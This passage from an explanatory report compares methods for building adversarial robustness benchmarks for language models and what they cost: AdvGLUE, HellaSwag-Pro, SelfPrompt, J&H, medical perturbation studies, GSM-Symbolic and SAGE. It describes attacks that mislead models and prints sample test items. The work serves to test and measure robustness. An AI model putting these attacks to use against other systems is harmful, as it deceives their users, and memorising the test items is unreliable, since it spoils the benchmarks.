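The rejection rate may not apply to the attacks that people never saw, because the two automatic filters push it in opposite directions. If an attack changes "a wonderful film" to "a dreadful film", the correct answer changes too, so all three models will probably change theirs, and the transferability filter will keep the example as a success. An attack that exploits a quirk of one model is more likely to be valid, but the filter removes it. The transferability filter probably raises the share of bad labels, while the limit on changed words probably lowers it. Finding out which effect is larger would require people to judge a sample of the discarded examples. At 10 cents per judgement, five votes on each of 200 examples would cost $100.

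Rejection rates also varied by attack. Across the five tasks, workers rejected 57% to 78% of the TextFooler examples they saw but only 22% to 54% of those from TextBugger, a difference that a single invalidity rate for "automatic attacks" would not show.

Wang and colleagues also report that people scored 85% to 92% on the kept examples, but this score does not independently confirm the labels. They calculated it by picking one of the five votes at random and comparing it with the majority. Every kept example had at least four matching votes, so the expected score could not fall below 80%. A new group of annotators would have provided a better test.

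### What other human checks found

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, an older program that also replaces words with synonyms. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model's prediction changed from positive to negative, so the attack counted as a success, although many readers would also have judged the edited review negative.

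Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning of the passage, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They considered an average of 4 acceptable. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked only how similar the two passages were. Morris and colleagues argue that this inflates the scores, because people may call two passages similar when only a few words differ.

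*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) traces part of the problem to words with several senses. It found that attacks using WordNet, a database of synonyms, ignore which sense a word has in the sentence. For example, "ride" and "motorbike" are related when someone is talking about transport, but not when a critic is describing a film.

*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a more favourable result for an attack that looks for sentences where a single synonym swap changes the model's answer. Annotators judged the sentiment of sentences from 100 successful attacks before and after the swap, and it stayed the same in 71% of cases. When the swap was made in the original sentences instead, sentiment stayed the same in 85% of cases. Some of the apparent changes may therefore come from inconsistent annotators or from swaps that were already poor in the original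 sentences.

The results look contradictory until one compares what people had to judge.

| Study | Attacks | Requirement for passing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | Four, including TextFooler | Every replaced word preserves the meaning | 1% to 4% pass (estimate) |
| Morris and colleagues | TextFooler and GeneticAttack | Average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for preserved meaning | Neither passes |
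| Wang and colleagues | Five word-level attacks, after automatic filtering | Four of five people choose the original label | 29% to 47% pass |
| *Double Perturbation* | One synonym attack | Same sentiment before and after the swap | 71% pass |

Correct labels matter most for a robustness benchmark, and more machine-made examples pass when people check only the label than when they check that the whole meaning is preserved. But between 29% and 71% of candidates still fail the label check, which is far too many to use them unchecked.

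Stricter automatic filters can do part of that work before anyone is paid. Morris and colleagues built a version of TextFooler that required the new words and sentences to be more similar to the originals, and added a grammar checker. People found that its changes preserved meaning better and were less noticeable. In one example it only changed "film" to "films" in a negative review, and BERT's answer still switched to positive. However, the attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The stricter filters are still worthwhile for a builder with plenty of source questions, because a failed attack uses only computing time, while each bad candidate that reaches people requires five judgements.

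### Language models as writers

These attack programs date from 2021 or earlier and mostly replace one word at a time. A modern language model can rewrite a whole question and produce new answer options. HellaSwag-Pro is the best-documented case of people checking such rewrites on a large scale. Li and colleagues had Qwen-Max turn each of 1,600 questions into seven types of variant.

A version of the earlier example about Anna illustrates the types. The original is "It is raining hard. Anna sets off for the bus and takes", and the options are an umbrella, sunglasses, a candle and a teaspoon.

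| Type | Altered question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Problem restatement | It's pouring, and Anna has to walk to her bus. She picks up | her folding umbrella |
| Reverse conversion | Anna takes an umbrella. What is the most likely situation? | It is raining hard and she is setting off for the bus |
| Causal inference | It is raining hard, and Anna takes an umbrella to the bus. Why? | To stay dry |
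| Sentence ordering | (1) She takes an umbrella. (2) Anna sees that it is raining. (3) She walks to the bus. | 2-1-3 |
| Scenario refinement | The sun is dazzling. Anna sets off for the bus and takes | sunglasses |
| Negative transformation | It is raining hard. Anna sets off for the bus and will not take | a teaspoon |
| Critical testing | Anna has a headache. She goes back to bed and takes | None of the above |

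Only the first type is a paraphrase. In the others, the model has to create a new question with a new correct answer, so more can go wrong. For example, if Anna's headache came on at the bus stop in the rain, "an umbrella" might still be a reasonable answer, and the critical-testing variant would fail.

The annotators saw the original question and the variant side by side, with both sets of options, both labels and the intended type. They checked the variant against a written definition of that type. For reverse conversion and causal inference, Qwen-Max wrote more wrong options than needed so that the weaker ones could be dropped. All 31 people who did the filtering had at least a bachelor's degree and experience with language annotation.

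### What the 46% yield means

The benchmark includes only 46% of the 24,260 candidates, but the share of valid candidates could be well above that. The final set has exactly one variant of each of the seven types for each of the 1,600 original questions, or 11,200 variants, and Qwen-Max wrote about 2.2 candidates for each variant. If two candidates for the same variant were both good, one would still have been left out.

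For SAGE, Li and colleagues followed the HellaSwag-Pro procedure with Qwen2.5-Max. Their automatic verifier accepted 86% of the variants on average, but fewer than half of those made by scenario refinement. The 86% is not a reliable estimate for HellaSwag-Pro's candidates, because Qwen2.5-Max may be better than the model used there and an automatic verifier can be too lenient. The results do suggest that the share of usable variants depends heavily on the type of variant. A builder on a small budget could leave out scenario refinement, but the benchmark would then no longer test whether models notice a changed situation.

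### What HellaSwag-Pro cost

The annotators earned 23 yuan an hour, or an average of 1.98 yuan per question. That is just over five minutes per question, about ten times the 30 seconds assumed for a simple label. At that rate, checking all 24,260 candidates once cost about 48,000 yuan and took about 2,090 hours, roughly a full working year for one person.

In SAGE, Li and colleagues put the cost of the human annotation at about $7,064. This matches the 48,000 yuan at an exchange rate of 6.8 yuan to the dollar, so the figure seems to cover one paid check per candidate and nothing else. The hourly wage was only about $3.40, and the cost would be very different elsewhere:

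| Hourly wage | Total | Per candidate | Per kept variant | Per original question, with all seven variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.40 (actual) | $7,064 | $0.29 | $0.63 | $4.42 |
| $12 | $25,100 | $1.03 | $2.24 | $15.70 |
| $50 | $104,400 | $4.30 | $9.32 | $65.30 |

A kept variant therefore costs more than 63 cents at higher wages. At $12 an hour, it costs about as much as an ANLI example, even though a model wrote the first draft.

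The total also leaves out some preparation. The English questions came from the existing HellaSwag benchmark, but Li and colleagues had to build the Chinese source set. Annotators checked another 18,169 entries for it, which would add about $5,300 at the same average pay. A smaller set would have cost less, since HellaSwag-Pro needed far fewer than the 12,000 questions it contains. The total excludes the fees for running Qwen-Max and the researchers' time as well.

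The researchers reviewed 100 of the variants kept after this checking and found that 95 followed the guidelines. At that rate, about 560 of all 11,200 variants would be faulty, though the sample is small enough that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 250 to 1,250. A similar review for SAGE, where a model did the screening, found that 86.6% of 350 variants were valid.

Three people who had not worked on the annotation answered 350 of the variants and scored 97%, which is a more independent check on the labels. This makes widespread labelling errors unlikely, but it does not show that each variant was of the intended type. Having five people check every candidate, as in AdvGLUE, would probably have caught more mistakes but raised the cost to about $35,000.

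### How much human time the machines saved

Wages differ so much between these projects that working time gives a fairer comparison. The AdvGLUE figures are based on an assumed 30 seconds per judgement, and the ANLI figures on the same estimates of checking time as before.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the examples | Human time per kept example |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | People | 7 to 8 minutes |
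| ANLI, round 2 | People | 14 minutes |
| AdvGLUE, TextFooler on MultiNLI | Attack program | 11 minutes |
| AdvGLUE, TextBugger on MultiNLI | Attack program | 4 minutes |
| HellaSwag-Pro | Language model | 11 minutes |

Checking was clearly faster than writing by hand only for the typos. The tasks differ, so the table cannot show how long people would have taken to write HellaSwag-Pro themselves. Writing seven variants of a question, each with plausible wrong options, might well have taken more than 11 minutes per variant. But once a model writes the drafts, checking them accounts for nearly all the remaining cost, and a better model reduces that cost only by producing fewer bad candidates or ones that are quicker to judge.

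HellaSwag-Pro has an advantage over ANLI and AdvGLUE because its variants did not have to fool a model to be included. Checking them therefore does not become more expensive as models improve, and the selection does not favor examples with wrong labels. However, stronger models may find many of the variants easy, and each of those will also have taken five minutes to check.

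## Whether a general benchmark says anything about a specialised field

ANLI, AdvGLUE and HellaSwag-Pro all test general language. A hospital or law firm could reuse one of them at almost no cost, but this is only useful if the results carry over to clinical notes or case files.

Results from a general benchmark might not carry over to a specialised field. The models may rank differently there, as in the invented pharmacy example, where the model that did best on a sound set of everyday questions was the worst on questions about medicines. Or the ranking may stay the same, but the models may fail in ways the general benchmark doesn't test. For example, a model that handles typos well in every field might still be misled by a citation of the wrong statute.

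To show either effect, a study has to test the same models with the same kind of alteration in both settings. If the general test uses typos and the medical test uses misleading advice, the type of alteration could explain the whole difference in results. The study also has to measure accuracy before and after the alteration, because models usually know less about medicine than about everyday life and may score lower on altered medical questions even if the alteration does no extra harm.

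### How SelfPrompt works

*SelfPrompt* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that general benchmarks are a poor guide to specialised fields and proposes a cheap replacement in which the tested model writes its own adversarial examples.

The raw material is a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Alan Turing, field of work, logic). Pei and colleagues used three: T-REx, which holds general facts from Wikipedia; WikiBio, which covers biology; and UMLS, a medical graph that experts built. The method has five steps:

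1. A program leaves a third of the triples alone and labels them "true". In another third it replaces the subject or object, so that Turing's field becomes opera, and labels them "entity error". In the rest it replaces the relation, so that logic becomes the position Turing played on a team, and labels them "predicate error".
2. A template turns each triple into a sentence, such as "Alan Turing works in the field of logic". Alternatively, the tested model writes the sentence.
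3. The tested model receives the triple, the sentence and the label. Its instructions are to rephrase the sentence so that the meaning stays the same but the label comes out differently. In some runs it also sees five examples.
4. Two filters remove rewrites that read badly or stray too far from the original.
5. The same model classifies the original sentences and the rewrites under the three labels.

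The labels are free because they come from the program that changed the triples, but they may not always be right. A reader who sees only "Albert Einstein discovered radium", one of the examples in the instructions, cannot tell whether someone replaced the discoverer or the verb. A random replacement can also produce a true statement, and in medicine only an expert would notice.

The fluency filter uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. It converts this into a score between 0 and 1:

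fluency = (1 − e^(−5/L)) ÷ (1 − e^(−5)), where L = ln(perplexity + e − 1)

The cut-off of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 74. The other filter turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine similarity c between the two lists:

similarity score = (e^(5c) − e^(−5)) ÷ (e^5 − e^(−5))

The cut-off here is 0.60, which requires a cosine of about 0.90. That is fairly strict, but two sentences with a high cosine can still differ in meaning. The instructions in step 3 could easily lead the model to change the meaning, since the easiest way to make a true sentence look false is to turn it into a false one. Pei and colleagues report no human check of the rewrites.

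### What SelfPrompt found

Pei and colleagues tested eight models under four conditions, with templates or model-written sentences and with or without examples. Each condition used 1,000 rewrites per model and graph. The table averages their published accuracies over the four conditions. Guessing would score 33%. A negative drop means the model did better on the rewrites.

| Model | Robust accuracy, general | Robust accuracy, medical | Drop, general | Drop, biology | Drop, medical |
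|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.0% | 48.0% | 0.3 | −2.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 44.2% | 14.4 | −2.3 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.7% | 42.2% | 7.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Phi-3-small | 59.3% | 42.0% | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.2% | 40.4% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 52.1% | 39.3% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 59.2% | 38.2% | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 32.7% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

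Pei and colleagues base their main conclusion on Google's two Gemma2 models. On their robustness score, the 9B model (nine billion parameters) beat the 2B model in all four general conditions but did worse in three of the four medical conditions and three of the four biological ones. The larger model's accuracy on the medical graph fell by 0.049, compared with 0.026 for the smaller model. They suggest that the smaller model may understand specialised text too poorly for misleading wording to affect it.

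But the larger model also had the bigger drop on general facts, 4.1 points against 2.8, so ranking the models by drop gives the same order in both fields. Before any rewriting, the larger model led by 7.3 points on general facts but by only 0.1 on medical ones, so in medicine a slightly larger drop was enough to put it behind. That reversal would still matter to a buyer, but it seems to come from missing medical knowledge rather than a particular weakness to altered medical text.

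The 2.3-point gap in medicine may also be partly due to chance. Each average is based on 4,000 rewrites, and if the answers before and after rewriting were independent, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 3 points between two models' drops. The true margin of error is probably smaller because both sets of answers concern the same facts, but calculating it would require the individual answers.

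### A score that penalises perfect accuracy

The SelfPrompt score combines the original accuracy O and the robust accuracy A:

R = sin(π/2 × A × (1 − O^j ÷ j)), with j = 1.7

Pei and colleagues reason that if two models have the same robust accuracy, the one with the lower original accuracy lost less and so deserves a higher score. Their formula achieves this, but it also lowers the score of accurate models that lose nothing.

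A model that answers everything correctly before and after rewriting has a bracket of 1 − 1/1.7, or 0.41, and a score of sin(0.65), or 0.60. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 85% has a bracket of 0.51. Multiplying that by 0.85 and by π/2 gives 0.68, so its score is sin(0.68), or 0.63.

| Original accuracy | Robust accuracy | Drop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.63 |
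| 76% | 76% | 0 | 0.68 |
| 33% (guessing) | 33% | 0 | 0.46 |

An unaffected model gets its best score at an accuracy of about 76%, and any further gain in accuracy worsens that score. None of the eight models reached 76%, so the flaw mattered less here than it would with a 2026 model.

At the accuracies in the study, the score mostly follows robust accuracy, which depends heavily on what the model knows. With templates and no examples, Gemma2-2B lost 1.9 points on general facts and 2.1 on medical ones, but its score fell from 0.62 on general facts to 0.52 on medical ones.

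### Is the SelfPrompt ranking reliable?

Each model is tested on attacks that it wrote itself, so a model can do well either because it resists misleading text or because it writes weak attacks. The filters make the rewrites similar in fluency and closeness to the original, but not in how misleading they are. GPT-4o lost 14.4 points on its own general rewrites, the most of any model, while GPT-4o-mini lost almost nothing. Pei and colleagues suggest that the mini version is more robust because it came out later, but it may instead be worse at writing attacks. Testing every model on the same rewrites would help distinguish these explanations.

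Pei and colleagues do not compare their ranking with one from AdvGLUE or any other human-annotated set. They acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to the unusual design of their score, but they could still have compared the plain accuracies. Instead, they check whether larger models in the same family are more robust on general facts, as they expect. The larger Gemma2 and Phi-3 models were more robust than the smaller ones, but GPT-4o scored below GPT-4o-mini in all four general conditions.

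If better results from larger models are evidence that the score is sound, then the Gemma2 result in medicine should count as evidence against it. Pei and colleagues instead treat that result as a discovery about medicine. They may be right, but showing that would take outside evidence that the score works in medicine.

Their data can still show how closely the general and medical rankings agree, a question they did not ask directly. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Averaging the printed scores gives a correlation of 0.76 across the eight models. But most of the medical scores printed for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral and Llama do not match the accuracies printed for them. In one row, three of the four scores are identical to those of other models in an earlier table, which suggests a copying error. Recalculating the scores from the accuracies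 gives a correlation of 0.33, and ranking the models by robust accuracy gives 0.36.

The correlation of 0.36 seems to support the worry about general benchmarks, but with only eight models, the underlying value could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.85. The rankings on the original sentences agree only a little better, at 0.48, so much of the reordering is present even without any attempt to mislead the models.

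### Misleading models with legal knowledge

For law, the clearest evidence concerns how models fail. *J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether legal material could mislead models that judge Chinese criminal cases. Each question gives the facts of a case and four crimes, one correct and three that lawyers easily confuse with it. In one case, a factory worker breaks safety rules and sets fire to a conveyor belt. The correct answer is negligently causing a serious accident, and arson is one of the wrong options.

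The attacks follow the steps of a legal argument. Some target the rule, for example by adding the law on arson as a reference. Others target the facts, by replacing words with synonyms or by adding elements of a similar crime. In Chinese criminal law, these elements are who acted, their state of mind, what they did, and which protected interest they harmed. The remaining attacks target the conclusion, for example by adding that a judge thought the worker had committed arson.

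Ten law graduate students listed the crimes that lawyers confuse, and legal experts annotated the synonyms and the elements. Hu and colleagues tested four general models and Farui, a legal model from Alibaba. These are some of their results on 3,323 questions:

| Change to the question | Farui (legal) | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM3 | LLaMA3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 77.7% | 73.4% | 67.9% | 67.1% |
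| Everyday word replaced by a synonym | 84.7% | 78.2% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 67.1% |
| "It was a fine day" added | 84.6% | 77.3% | 73.5% | 69.2% | 66.9% |
| Legal terms replaced by legal synonyms | 80.3% | 72.2% | 68.1% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Elements of a similar crime added, from the statute | 74.6% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.0% | 59.6% |
| A judge's wrong opinion added | 55.5% | 62.7% | 52.0% | 37.9% | 47.8% |

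The changes involving everyday synonyms and the weather had almost no effect on the models' performance and left their ranking the same. Someone who tested only those changes would have concluded that all five models were robust. The legal changes reduced performance far more and also altered the ranking. Baichuan2 fell from second to fourth when the question included elements of a similar crime, and Farui lost first place when a judge gave a wrong opinion.

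Hu and colleagues report each drop as a share of the original accuracy. The largest was 44%, or 30 percentage points, for LLaMA3 with the judge's opinion. The templates printed in the paper swap the judge and the lawyer, so it is not certain which opinion did the most harm. With the other opinion, Farui scored 66.0% and stayed first.

Some of the attacks may make test items invalid. Adding an element of arson to the facts could turn the case into arson, making the old label wrong. Hu and colleagues used legal experts to prevent this, but the main paper does not give the share of additions they rejected. Adding a judge's opinion does not change the facts, but a person unsure of the answer might reasonably give it some weight. The models are also old by 2026 standards.

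J&H shows that alterations borrowed from general benchmarks can miss a model's main weaknesses in law. J&H has no everyday questions, so it cannot show whether a general benchmark would rank these models correctly.

### The same alteration on general and medical questions

Published correlations between general and specialised robustness rankings are hard to find. The closest substitute comes from two separate studies that replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. If Anna's options are an umbrella, a candle, a comb and a teaspoon, and the umbrella is correct, "None of the other answers" replaces the umbrella.

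*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) applied this to about 13,300 MMLU questions. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and a clinician checked every result. Five models appear in both studies in the same or a similar version.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered | Drop on MMLU | Drop on MedQA |
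|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% | 60% | 12 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 24 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 26 | 26 or 37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 46 | 34 or 26 |
| Llama 70B | 78% | 30% | 48 | 38 |

Two rows have alternative figures because the medical study's text and table attribute the drops to different models. If the text is right, the five models rank in the same order in both studies. If the table is right, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places and the rank correlation is 0.9. For robust accuracy, the correlation is 0.9 or 0.8, depending on which is right.

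This result supports using general benchmarks much more than the SelfPrompt data does, but the comparison is rough. Only o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appear under the same name in both studies. The MMLU study used a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3, while the medical study listed DeepSeek-R1 without a size and used Llama 3.3. The models also had to answer the MMLU questions with a single letter but could reason step by step on MedQA, which may explain why most of the medical drops are smaller. MMLU also includes medical subjects, so it is not purely general. The five models differ so much that almost any reasonable test might put them in a similar order.

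In the same MMLU data, o3-mini had the highest overall accuracy on the altered English questions of all the models that Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested. Altering the questions lowered its accuracy only from 99% to 97% on high-school mathematics, but from about 63% to 20% on professional law, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1 still scored about 51% on the altered law questions. (These accuracies are converted from the study's chance-corrected scores.) A law firm that chose a model by overall accuracy would have picked one that did very badly on the altered law questions.

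Part of that result may come from faulty questions. Law exam questions often ask for the strongest argument, and removing that option can make the next strongest one correct. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used a program to exclude questions with options such as "all of the above", but nobody checked whether "None of the other answers" was right in the remaining questions. When the clinician checked this for MedQA, only 68 of the 100 questions passed. If a similar share of the law questions were faulty, a model that chose the best remaining option would often be marked wrong for an answer a lawyer would accept.

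Another weakness of this alteration is that the correct answer is always the same, so a model that always chose "None of the other answers" would score 100%. Some of the difference between models may therefore reflect a general tendency to pick or avoid that option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid it because it is usually wrong in real exams.

### Which alterations matter in medicine

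Medical studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit the pattern Hu and colleagues found in law, where misleading content does more harm than new wording. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) compared the two on three sets of questions. Adding false medical content lowered the open models' scores by 6.8 points on average and GPT-4.1-Nano's by 8.0. Replacing professional terms with lay language lowered the open models' scores by 1.8 points and did not lower GPT-4.1-Nano's.

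The gap was wider in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025), which used MedQA. Changes within a single message had a modest effect, but when a follow-up message added misleading context, every model's accuracy fell by more than 30% on average. OpenAI's models largely resisted a plain suggestion of the wrong answer but were very vulnerable to misleading context, so testing only one of the two would have given the wrong impression of their robustness.

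*Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models on the self-assessment* (2025) tested models on neurosurgery board questions and found that adding one irrelevant sentence containing a medical term cut accuracy by up to 20.4%. General-purpose open models lost the most accuracy. In J&H, the irrelevant sentence "It was a fine day" had almost no effect, so the drop may come from the medical vocabulary, although the two studies used different models and questions.

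Evidence is mixed on whether a model trained for the field avoids the problem. Farui usually lost less than the general models in J&H, but with the judge's opinion it lost 29 points, almost as much as LLaMA3. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) reworded clinical questions without changing their meaning and found several medical models among the most stable, but strong general models often matched them. It concludes that specialisation does not reliably predict robustness in either direction. In *CLINIC* (2025), medical models gave less consistent answers to health questions than GPT-4o-mini and large open models did.

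Medicine may also be too broad a category. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) found that model rankings differed between medical benchmarks. In the public health study, false content greatly reduced Mistral-7B's performance on two of the question sets, while Llama 3.1-8B stayed stable on all of them. A benchmark built from exam questions might therefore be a poor guide to how well a model summarises discharge letters, even though both tasks are medical.

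### Why specialised sets cost more

Qualified annotators are scarce and expensive, and a specialised set needs them for more of the work, because a change that would be harmless in ordinary text can alter a diagnosis or a verdict. An automatic attack that turns "hypertension" into "hypotension" changes only a few letters but reverses the condition. Replacing "mg" with "mcg" divides a dose by a thousand. In the conveyor-belt case, a paraphrase that dropped "negligently" could remove the difference between an accident and arson. Filters that count changed words or compare embeddings may miss all of these changes, and so may a crowd worker.

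Assuming $100 an hour and five minutes per question, the clinician's check of 100 altered MedQA questions would cost about $830, or $12 for each of the 68 that passed. That pays for only one opinion per question, and the alteration was very simple.

One expert's opinion on each case may not be enough. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected three expert readings for each of 800 clinical cases. They altered the patient's gender cues, the style of the language, or the format, for example by turning a case into a summary. The language models' treatment choices were more sensitive to gender and style, while the experts' choices were more sensitive to format, even though the changes were not supposed to affect the clinical content.

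This makes the label uncertain. If clinicians choose a different treatment after reading a summary, the summary may have left out something important, or the clinicians may be inconsistent. A benchmark that copies the old label to the new version would mark the model wrong for choosing the same treatment as the clinicians. Finding out which explanation is right takes several readings of both versions. At the same assumed rates, the 2,400 readings in MedPerturb would cost $20,000, or $25 per case.

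J&H offers a way to spread some of this cost over many questions. Once experts have listed which crimes lawyers confuse and which legal terms are interchangeable, a program can apply the lists to many cases. Hu and colleagues' two datasets contained about 19,000 questions, so if the lists took 200 hours at $50 an hour, they would add only about 50 cents per question. Someone would still have to check a sample of the finished questions, because a synonym may be safe in one case but not in another.

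SelfPrompt also depends on earlier work by experts, who had to build the medical graph that a program now draws free labels from. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that building a graph would cost money in a field that lacks one. Even an existing graph may hold only simple facts about drugs and diseases, while the hospital wants to know whether a model can be misled about a patient.

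## Building a set automatically and checking its examples

SelfPrompt needs no human annotators for its labels because each label follows from which facts a program changed. Other automatic methods get their labels differently, and the source of the labels largely determines which mistakes a builder has to look for.

| Method | Source of the label | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and typos | The program copies the old label | "It is rainign hard. What shoud Anna take?" Label: umbrella | The edit changes the correct answer |
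| Templates | A formula computes the label | "Anna buys 6 umbrellas at $10 each and splits the bill among 4 people. What does each pay?" Label: $15 | The label is right, but the new numbers make the question harder |
| Free rewriting | The language model that writes the question also writes the label | "The sun is dazzling. Anna sets off for the bus and takes" Label: sunglasses | The model drops a detail or leaves two correct options |

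Rules cost almost nothing, but a program applies them without regard to what a question is about. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), a program added city names to multiple-choice items, and some of the names became plausible answers, especially in questions about places. For instance, "Venice" might be a plausible answer to a question about canals.

### Templates with computed answers

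*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates. Each template specifies the names and numbers that can change, the range for each number, and any conditions the numbers must meet. In the umbrella question, the answer is the number of umbrellas times the price, divided by the number of people. A condition would require this answer to be a whole number. If umbrellas were $10 each, six umbrellas split among four people would pass, but five would not, because each person would owe $12.50.

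They generated 50 versions of each question, or 5,000 in all, and checked them in four ways:

1. A program confirmed that none of the original values remained in the template.
2. It also confirmed that the original values met the conditions and gave the original answer.
3. People read ten random versions from each template.
4. After testing the models, people looked again at any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

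The fourth check is a cheap way to find faulty formulas, because nearly every model's answer will differ from the wrong one that the formula gives. Checking matters more for templates than for single questions because one mistake can affect every problem made from the template. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) describes TemplateGSM, for which GPT-4 wrote 7,473 templates that produced about 7.47 million problems, so one bad template means about 1,000 bad problems. A program verifies the answers, but it can't check whether the wording makes sense. In the printed example, a woman implausibly sells 238 air fryers to her friends in a single month.

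Even with correct labels, the results can mislead. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models did worse on the new versions than on the originals and took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the numbers in the new versions tended to be larger than in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar. Once they allowed for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of those eight. Those four models may have had more trouble with arithmetic than with unfamiliar versions of a problem.

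A non-significant result does not prove that a model is robust, and all 20 models tested were open and had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Templates are also limited because fifty versions of one question share most of its difficulty, so 5,000 versions of 100 questions carry much less information than 5,000 separate questions. Długosz and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model that gives each template its own baseline difficulty.

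Several related sets change other features of the GSM8K questions. Długosz and colleagues list GSM-Ranges, which uses much larger numbers, GSM-Identity, which rewrites problems into equivalent ones, and GSM-Plus, which is slightly older than GSM-Symbolic and does not use templates. Researchers still use the original GSM-Symbolic templates. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) draws new versions of the questions from them through Reasoning Gym, a library of generated tasks. *LPDS* (2026) combines them with FinChain and EngTrace, which provide templates for finance and engineering, so the method extends beyond school mathematics.

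Mirzadeh and colleagues do not report what their templates cost. If each of the 100 templates took an hour and each of the 1,000 manual reviews took a minute, at $50 an hour the set would cost about $5,800, or $1.17 per question. Another 5,000 versions would cost almost nothing, but they would cover the same 100 problems. The method also works only for questions whose answers a formula can compute. A hospital could use it to test a model on drug doses, but not on whether a patient's symptoms need urgent attention.

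### Free rewriting

A language model can rewrite almost any question, but there is no guarantee that the original answer will still be correct. *SAGE*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, includes a typical problem among its examples. An MMLU question asks which structure a business should adopt to sell equity shares "to the public", and the answer is a corporation. The rewritten question says only that the founders want to attract investors by offering equity shares. A corporation is probably still the best answer, but the rewrite omits the detail that ruled out the other structures.

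One precaution is to give the model that writes the examples a narrower task. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to keep the meaning and avoid negations when it paraphrased their benchmark questions. This makes wrong labels less likely, but the resulting set can't test whether models handle negation.

Mei, Levy and Wang (2023), in *ASSERT*, took more risk to get new situations. They started from dangerous advice, such as tying a plastic bag to one's head to avoid inhaling toxic chemicals, and had ChatGPT replace first the situation and then the action. The new advice was supposed to stay dangerous, so they kept the label "unsafe". They kept 3,564 of 8,315 examples, or 43%.

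The 43% is weak evidence of how many labels were right, because the check only compared examples with each other. Crowd workers ranked five examples at a time from least to most harmful, and Mei and colleagues kept those with an average rank above 3. The average rank in any group of five is 3, so this rule removes roughly half the examples even if all of them are dangerous. It would also keep some examples from a group of five safe ones. Asking workers "Is this advice dangerous?" about each example would have tested the labels directly.

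### How SAGE works

SAGE uses one model to write variants and another to check them. Both start from Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 600 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The process has four steps.

1. **Train the verifier.** The training data are 10,096 variants from the HellaSwag-Pro project with the human judgements on them. For each, the verifier sees the original question, the variant and the type of change requested. It learns to output 1 if the variant is of the right type, has the right label and has only one correct answer, and 0 otherwise.
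2. **Train the generator.** The second model learns to imitate 5,039 variants that people had accepted.
3. **Reward the generator.** The generator writes eight variants for each request and the verifier scores them. Training then makes accepted variants more likely and rejected ones less likely.
4. **Filter the output.** The generator writes variants of the source questions, and the verifier discards those it rejects. This continues until there are 2,400 accepted variants of each of the seven types, or 16,800 in total.

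The third step uses a method called GRPO, which compares each variant with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If the verifier accepts six of eight variants, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted variant then has an advantage of 0.58 and each rejected one −1.73, so training discourages each rejected variant more strongly than it encourages each accepted one. If the verifier accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from them, including any faulty variants the verifier missed.

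The larger verifiers, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were each about one point less accurate than the smallest. Li and colleagues also tried a verifier that judged the three requirements separately and accepted a variant only if it passed all three. Its accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 90.2% for a single overall judgement.

### What the 91.8% pass rate means

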